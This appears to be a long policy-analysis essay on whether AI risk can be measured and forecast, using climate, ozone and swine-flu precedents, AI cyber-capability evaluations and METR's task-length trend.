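One reason is that the curve established only that carbon dioxide was rising and, together with figures for fuel use, that people were responsible. It could not show how much the planet would warm, how much damage that would do, or who should pay to prevent it, so a government could accept all the data and still dispute how large the losses would be.

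The larger obstacle was probably cost. Carbon dioxide came from almost every power station, vehicle and furnace in the world, and for decades nothing could replace fossil fuels cheaply. By contrast, a comment on Pielke's essay quotes Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, who observed in 1988 that only 38 companies made CFCs and that "you can put them all in one room". In the action threshold, each country faced a high cost *C* and could prevent only a small share *e* of the damage on its own. Better measurements of carbon dioxide would not have changed *C* or *e*. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) called the ozone case "remarkably particular", and the contrast with carbon dioxide supports that description.

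These two cases show that governments can act before a trend in the harm is established, and that they do not always act once they have a credible trend. The cases differed in too many other ways to show how much a credible trend improves the odds of a good decision.

### Steinhardt's case for measuring AI

In 2026 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued that AI governance needs comparable measurements because "we can't regulate what we can't measure". He sees three uses for measurement, all with precedents. It can inform strategy, as the Keeling curve did. It can change incentives, as when satellites traced methane leaks to particular companies, which now repair major leaks within days. It can make rules enforceable, as machines that simulate driving did for American fuel-economy standards.

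Steinhardt's examples of the first use for AI are Epoch AI's figures on training compute and the research organisation METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. He wants public scores for bad behaviour such as deception and flattery, because developers already compete on performance rankings. He also wants standard tests, because a law requiring developers to evaluate their models is hard to enforce if each developer designs its own evaluation. Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, builds tools of this kind, so he has an interest in the conclusion, though his argument does not depend on that interest.

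The ozone case supports only part of the slogan. Governments regulated CFCs without being able to measure the harm, but they could count the tonnes that companies produced and imported, and they set limits on those amounts. Measurement seems to have been more necessary for enforcing the limits than for deciding to impose them. If so, Steinhardt's argument supports standard tests and methods of counting computing power more strongly than it supports a general index of AI progress.

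The comparison with carbon dioxide has other weaknesses. Steinhardt himself notes that the causal chain from emissions to warming was clear, while it is less obvious what to track for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, but two AI systems with the same score may pose very different risks, depending on their safeguards and users. Measuring carbon dioxide doesn't change how much of it is in the air, but developers can train a model to do well on a published test. Keeling could sample the air without permission, but outside researchers often need a company's cooperation to examine its best models.

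Steinhardt's other proposal is to make safe behaviour cheaper, and it seems to have stronger historical support. He thinks cheap wind and solar power have probably done more than anything else to reduce emissions. For AI, he would lower the cost of evaluations, since a single set can take METR months of staff time, and develop ways for auditors to examine a model without seeing a company's secrets. Like substitutes for CFCs, these tools would make a rule easier to pass even without stronger evidence of danger.

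### How often precaution raises a false alarm

Books about supposedly baseless environmental scares have included both ozone depletion and global warming. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined how many alleged false alarms were real ones. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had imposed a rule or other measure to reduce a suspected risk, and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international scientific bodies where they could, and otherwise on national reviews or journal articles.

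| Hansen and Tickner's judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics ignored other dangers of the same thing | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| A real false alarm | 4 | Warning labels on saccharin |

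Besides saccharin, the genuine false alarms were a campaign to vaccinate Americans against swine flu, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings and that fear of a false alarm should not prevent justified precaution.

The review is good evidence that critics exaggerate, but its figure of 4 out of 88 doesn't measure how often precautionary rules turn out to be mistaken. The list contains cases that critics chose to publicise, most of them from a handful of books, so it would omit pointless rules that nobody wrote about and most of the rules that worked. Hansen and Tickner also had no comparable count of missed warnings. The agency's earlier volume had deliberately collected such cases, so comparing the two sets cannot show which error is more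 common.

The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. Proving that something is harmless usually takes much longer than raising a doubt about it, and a ban may end the exposure that researchers would need to study. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless and regulated, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. The definition also excludes very expensive rules against real but tiny risks, which are what many critics mean by overregulation.

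In *Regulatory False Positives*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Cox (2007) objects to the "real risk" category. He says the researchers sometimes treated deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which would help explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they stand by the main finding. They are probably right that many alleged false alarms were not false, though the true number of false alarms remains uncertain.

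### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. In March, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying he would "rather be ahead of the curve than behind it".

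Hansen and Tickner find that the experts relied heavily on supposed cycles. One theory held that major epidemics came every eleven years, based on those in the United States in 1946, 1957 and 1968. That record contained only two intervals, and it pointed to an epidemic in 1979, not the following winter. Another theory held that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years, which raised fears of a repeat of 1918. Neither pattern had a long enough record or a well-understood mechanism, so both would have failed most tests of a credible trend. The experts also had better reasons for concern. New strains often appeared at the end of one flu season and came back in force the next, and no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic.

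The decision was easier to defend on cost. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, it was worth spending $135 million as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. But officials had underestimated the cost. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The government suspended the campaign after vaccinating about 40 million people, and the flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. The campaign cost about $225 million including lawsuits and settlements, which would have raised the threshold to about 12%.

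Some evidence had suggested that the danger was smaller than officials feared. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. A study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. The campaign continued anyway, although its director later said officials had reconsidered it three times.

Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and the possible death toll. But one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested an alternative to vaccinating everybody at once, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have kept most of the protection without exposing millions of people to side effects, provided health workers could distribute the vaccine in time. In 1957 they had given only about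 a quarter of the doses before the flu struck, so the worry about delay was reasonable. According to the minutes, however, the committee never really discussed the idea.

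## Projecting risk without assuming new capabilities

Arguments about AI risk often start with whether a dangerous ability will exist at all. In 1976, by contrast, officials already knew that influenza could kill people and disagreed mainly about whether one strain would spread. A regulator can avoid much of the argument about AI by projecting risk only from abilities that AI systems have already shown in tests. This projection is easier to defend, though it may underestimate the risk.

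### Four claims, from least to most assumption

People who say that AI will make a harm more common may mean any of four things. The table ranks these claims by how much they assume, using break-ins to computer networks as the example.

| Claim | Example | What the forecaster assumes |
|---|---|---|
| An existing ability spreads | More criminals start using a hacking tool that already works | People keep adopting the tool |
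| An existing ability becomes cheaper or more reliable | The same break-in costs a tenth as much, or fails less often | Costs or error rates keep falling |
| An ability improves along the same measure until it crosses a harmful level | A system that can enter weakly defended networks becomes able to enter well-defended ones | The trend continues beyond the observed range, and the harmful level is where the forecaster thinks it is |
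| A new ability appears | A system invents a type of attack that no system has managed before | Something happens that past measurements give no direct way to predict |

A new capability is an ability that no existing system has shown in testing. Harm can increase greatly without one if existing capabilities become more widespread, cheaper or more reliable. For example, an attack that costs $1,000 and brings in $300 on average is not worth attempting. If the cost falls to $100, the attack becomes profitable without any new capability.

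People disagree about whether improvement past a harmful level counts as a new capability. Projecting it can be seen as only extending a trend line, as Farmer and Lafond did with the cost of solar panels, but the capability is new by the definition above because no system has yet done the harmful thing. The answer can depend on how the ability is described. Systems can already break into networks and are getting better at it, but if the ability is described as "breaking into well-defended networks", they lack it until one of them succeeds. The extension is more convincing when it stays close to the observed range and when easy and hard tasks form a single scale. Even then, it seems sensible to report it separately from projections of spread and cost, so that readers who reject it can still use the rest.

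### Reasons to leave new capabilities out

The main advantage of assuming no new capabilities is that researchers can check the premises now, by measuring how many people use a tool, what an attack costs and how often it works. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be very capable can accept those figures and still conclude that a harm is growing.

A known mechanism also makes it easier to choose a remedy. If attackers get in through default passwords, a government can require companies to change them, but nobody can write such a specific rule against an attack that does not exist yet. In the action threshold, targeting a known mechanism tends to raise *e*, the share of the loss that the rule prevents, and to lower the rule's cost.

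A third reason is credibility. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warned that if advocates predicted great danger from the next generation of models and progress then stalled, policymakers would distrust their later warnings. A plateau would not discredit a projection that assumed no progress. Leicht expected any plateau to be temporary. Meanwhile, computing power would keep getting cheaper and more people would depend on AI, so the next advance could be very fast and reach many users at once. He advised governments to build the expertise to monitor the field instead of basing policy on one forecast.

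A projection that assumes no new capabilities is still uncertain. For example, whether a hacking tool spreads depends on what criminals want and how defenders respond. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step toward a catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on the probability of catastrophe

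An alternative is to ask experts for a single probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. That probability has to account for every source of risk, including abilities nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such numbers.

They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. The second is to use a reliable theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.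 The third is personal judgement, but people's judgements differ enormously.

Their main example is a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting other events, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave figures close to zero. A rule that required action above a 1% risk would therefore apply under the median expert's estimate but not under the median superforecaster's.

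It is hard to tell from track records which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule, a common scoring method, and about a trillion under another common rule.

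Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If both instead answered the same thousand or so questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between zero and 1%, the more skilled one would usually get the better score under the logarithmic rule. But few people have a track record on a thousand such questions, and skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

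Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that when a government limits people's freedom, it owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one.

The best reply is probably Aryeh Englander's comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil. Englander agreed that the estimates were unreliable but pointed out that the risk could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked that the policies also help if it is high. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is defensible, but it is a choice about who should bear the risk of error, which the unreliability of the estimates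 does not settle.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of numbers, arguing that probabilities make forecasters accountable and complement scenarios. This is convincing for events that happen, or fail to happen, within a few years. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project that applies the idea to AI by asking AI forecasters about losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, which may give them some evidence about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

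Harford doubts that even an accurate number would be enough. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but that analysts can ask experts for things other than probabilities.

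Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that these estimates cannot justify a restrictive law on their own. Their objections apply much less to projections that assume no new capability. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects because forecasters can build a relevant track record. They also ask for less justification when the stakes are lower.

### More attacks with familiar methods

Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 fit the restricted approach well. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, software that sets AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a network. Security specialists had designed them for authorised testing.

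*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". The NCSC nevertheless described "an uplift in capability". The two statements are compatible if the second refers to speed, cost and persistence. The tools search exhaustively and learn from failure, and attackers can run them cheaply on open models, which anyone can download, or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Attackers can now find in minutes an exposed key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

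There is also some evidence of spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines. A single count does not establish a trend, and some of the users may have been legitimate testers.

In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC had judged it almost certain that AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, increasing the number of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. This forecast assumed no new ability. It was right about the direction but less accurate about the method. Infosecurity Magazine describes the autumn's attacks as relying on even simpler openings, such as default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems.

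The NCSC said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It advised organisations to limit how many requests an account can make and to plant decoy credentials that would reveal an intruder. The frameworks are also easy to detect because they are noisy, though later versions may not be.

The weak point is measurement, because the NCSC gave no figure for the "marked rise", and its annual totals are too few and too erratic to show a direction. It dealt with 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. For the following year, ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives only 80. The NCSC may have changed how it counts, and the period covered by the later total ended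 just before the reported rise.

### What else could explain Japan's figures

Japan has better numbers. Companies there must report a breach of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. Reports therefore rose from about 10 a day in September to about 52 a day in early October.

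AI may be responsible for only part of this increase, or conceivably none of it. The reports cover unauthorised access by any method. *Double Trouble* says only that people think AI tools helped in many of the breaches, and Jiji Press' *Japan Firms Increasingly Targeted by Cyberattacks* says that AI may be contributing.

One attack on a cloud provider can also lead to reports from many of its customers. If ten such attacks had each produced 50 reports, they would account for 500 of the 830. The remaining 330 would still be about 21 a day, twice September's rate, but the increase would be much smaller.

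Reports also record when a company discovers a breach, which may be long after the attack. News of other breaches could have prompted companies to examine their systems and find old intrusions. And the commission had never released preliminary figures before, so outsiders cannot check how much such figures usually change.

The largest breaches offer a partial check, since a company is less likely to overlook or ignore the loss of millions of records. Six breaches between April and mid-October each exposed the data of more than 10 million people, and four of them were among the October reports. If the six were independent and equally likely to be reported on any day, the chance of four or more falling in those 16 days would be about 1 in 1,800. But the breaches may have shared a cause, and people looked at this period because it was unusual.

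Something probably changed in Japan, and the monthly figures had been rising since July. The figures don't measure how much AI contributed. Since the frameworks are easy to detect, investigators could compare the share of break-ins that show traces of them before and after September. That would be better evidence than the total number of breaches.

### From a small test network to a hardened one

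Test results for the newest models differ from the evidence from attacks. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

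AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with strong security and no planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost less than half as much per success as GPT-6 Astra.

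The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a configuration error let the models start in a better position than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it "perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help, given the standard of security the NCSC often finds there.

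It is hard to say whether this was improvement on the same measure or a new ability. Both tests ended in control of a simulated company network, which suggests improvement. But the Astra models also did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier networks. In April, a forecaster who counted only demonstrated abilities would have left this research out of the forecast.

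Once a system has shown an ability under test, a forecaster can predict that the ability will spread without assuming any new capability. Haigh cites AISI reporting that open models trail the best ones by four to six months, and he expects open models with similar cyber abilities during 2027. If one appeared six months after the December test, a rule with an 18-month policy lag would arrive a year late, even if the government had decided on it the day AISI published. A regulator who considers only demonstrated abilities may therefore have too little time to put a rule in place.

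### Do abilities appear suddenly?

AI researchers have argued since 2022 about whether jumps like this one are predictable. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some arithmetic problems, for example, scores stayed close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply.

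Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the scoring. If a task has *k* steps, and a model gets each one right with probability *p* independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *p^k*. Applied to a 32-step attack, the formula gives these results:

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
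|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Steady improvement in each step can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then look like a breakthrough. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to scores that gave partial credit, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring methods.

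By the same formula, Claude Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10 required its success rate on each step to rise only from about 96.3% to 98.4%. This estimate is rough because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry a failed step. With only ten attempts per version, chance alone could have produced the difference.

A second evaluator's results suggest that scoring explains part of the December jump as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same sets of tasks. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. These gains are large but much smaller than the change on AISI's network, where the success rate went from zero to 100%.

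Wei and colleagues had acknowledged that all-or-nothing scores could hide gradual progress, though they doubted that this explained every case. Regulators still have a problem after this debate, because harm is often all-or-nothing too. A thief who gets through nine doors out of ten steals nothing. Measuring the separate steps could give earlier warning, but only if regulators already know which steps the harm requires, and they may not when a system finds a route nobody had thought of.

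### Forecasters who expected too little

A projection that leaves out new capabilities will be too low whenever new capabilities arrive, and recently they have arrived faster than most people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

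The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

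He blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, but it is a doubling, which on a logarithmic scale is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Earlier results show a similar bias. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 short-term questions from its 2022 tournament and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). But both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone using the extinction estimates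 should prefer the superforecasters'. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023 in which machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters' were still too low.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. The exception was Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks and the only one that bears directly on the cyber example, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

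Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many of them were about benchmarks. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. This exception matters to regulators because it suggests that capability can grow faster than expected without its effects on society also growing faster than expected.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal observes that a trend line fitted to deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, because it would describe current technology and not the future systems people worry about.

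Excluding new abilities from a projection can reverse a decision. Suppose existing abilities create a 3% probability of harm, and a rule is worthwhile only if that probability exceeds 4%, as in the earlier $2 billion example. The government would not adopt the rule. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a new ability that would raise the probability of harm to 30%. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30%, or 5.7%, and the rule becomes worthwhile. The decision changes once the new ability is more than about 3.7% likely. A regulator could publish this break-even figure with the restricted projection, so that people who disagree about future AI can see how likely a new ability would have to be to justify the rule.

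## Testing one AI trend: the length of tasks that systems can complete

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit research organisation. METR estimates the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This length is the system's time horizon, and METR's chart shows time horizons growing exponentially since 2019. The chart has had some influence on policy. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*, and Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped start campaigns to slow AI development. This influence makes the trend a good case for applying the five tests of a credible trend.

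### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR collects self-contained computer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks, times their attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as each task's length. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. An AI system then attempts every task several times.

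For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *a* reflects the system's overall ability, and *b* is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. At *p* = 0.5 it is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes.

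For example, METR estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The two lengths, 289 and 27 minutes, are 3.42 doublings apart, so *b* is 1.386/3.42, or 0.405, and *a* is 0.405 × log₂(289), or 3.31.

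| Length of task for a person | Predicted chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by only a third, so a small change in performance changes the horizon a lot. If a system succeeded on 60% of five-hour tasks instead of 50%, and its odds fell at the same rate, its horizon would be ten hours instead of five.

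METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, and that AI systems usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. People often mistake the horizon for the time an AI system can work unattended. Success rates can vary widely between tasks close to a system's 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

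### The record up to May 2026

The March 2025 paper found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 systems. The doubling times changed:

| Systems included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
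|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both columns cover mostly the same systems, so most of the difference comes from the tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A regulator estimating the time for three doublings could have gotten 16 months from the old tasks, 13 from the new ones, or less than nine by counting only systems since 2024.

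METR measured some of the same systems on both the old and new tasks, as a careful analyst does when changing a measure. It could not do this for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the record before 2023 still relies on those three systems' results on the old tasks. This is also why the two figures in the top row agree so closely.

The growth is far larger than the uncertainty in the measurements. METR's estimate for a single system is often uncertain by a factor of two (one doubling) in either direction, while the record from early 2019 to late 2025 covers about 12 doublings. METR's interval for the long-run doubling time is 162 to 223 days. The recent speed-up is less certain because it is based on fewer systems and METR gave no interval for the rates since 2024.

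### How the test ran out of hard tasks

The revised collection was nearly saturated within a few months, as METR reported in its *February 2026 progress report*. METR had timed people on only 5 of the collection's 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the other 26 would take. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 and initially put its horizon at about 14 and a half hours.

In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. A penalty on steep slopes, called regularisation, had made the curves too shallow. For the strongest systems, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons had been overestimated. The correction shortened recent horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's fell to about 12 hours. Its 95% interval was still wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the system had failed too few tasks to show where its limit was.

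In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry tested other choices the organisation could reasonably have made. The table shows how some of them would change Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The last row comes from an experiment in which Barry altered the data to show how the curve behaves.

| Change | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|
| Use a different reasonable curve | As low as about 8 hours |
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
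| Allow for errors in the estimated task lengths | Roughly 7 to 9 hours, very uncertain |
| Pretend the system passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |

The last result is counterintuitive because strictly better performance gives a shorter horizon. The curve is fitted on the assumption that a strong system passes nearly every very easy task, so a few careless failures on those tasks flatten it, and METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end. All these figures are within the 95% interval, but almost every change Barry tried shortened the horizons of recent systems. Barry thinks the biggest uncertainty is which tasks happen to be in the collection.

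On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This was the last point added to the chart in its old form. A month earlier, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee had asked whether the chart might soon be obsolete.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that Claude Mythos had exhausted the tasks only because METR asked for 50% success, and that an 80% or 95% standard would leave plenty of room for improvement. This is a good reason to report several thresholds. METR says the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend, but it is no easier to estimate. According to Barry, other reasonable curves could double the 80% estimate.

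METR resumed measurement on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended work, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. AI systems were weaker where the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

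The new version therefore measures a broader range of abilities than the old one, and the lengths of its longest tasks are again estimates. There were also no new measurements for six months, so a law that depended on the horizon would have had no current data just when the best systems had become too capable for the test to measure well.

### Whether the human times can be trusted

Nathan Witkin made the harshest criticism of the chart in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026). He argues that the tasks are unrealistic, that the human times are badly inflated, and that, with both problems, the chart supports no useful conclusion.

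His points about realism rely mostly on limitations that METR itself acknowledges. A program must be able to score every task, which rules out much open-ended work. The tasks involve no other people or AI systems, a single mistake rarely carries a penalty, and the setting changes only when the person or system doing the task acts. The original paper also sorted the tasks by how closely they resembled messy real work, and no system succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

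METR accepts most of this. In its answers to common questions, it describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and reports that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. It also denies that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate a day's work. The messy-task result is from early 2025, when the best horizons were about an hour, so it is weak evidence of how later systems would do.

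Witkin's criticisms of the human times are more damaging. METR had only about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people from its own professional network. It paid them by the hour, which gave most of them a reason to work slowly, although it also offered bonuses for speed. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than such contractors on problems from METR's code. METR replies that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer who did not know the project. This definition is reasonable, but it makes the horizon a poor guide to how much of an experienced engineer's work AI can replace.

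He also suspects that AI systems have seen many of the tasks in training, because METR or others have published some of them. Barry recalculated the horizons without the published tasks, and the results are fairly reassuring. Most horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, though Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, mainly because of its results on five machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

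Defenders of the chart often reply that errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans do not affect the trend. If every task takes a fifth as long as METR thinks, every horizon is five times too long, but the doubling time is the same. Witkin answers that the error may grow with task length, because a specialist might save hours on a long task and only seconds on a short one. In that case, the true growth would be slower than the chart shows.

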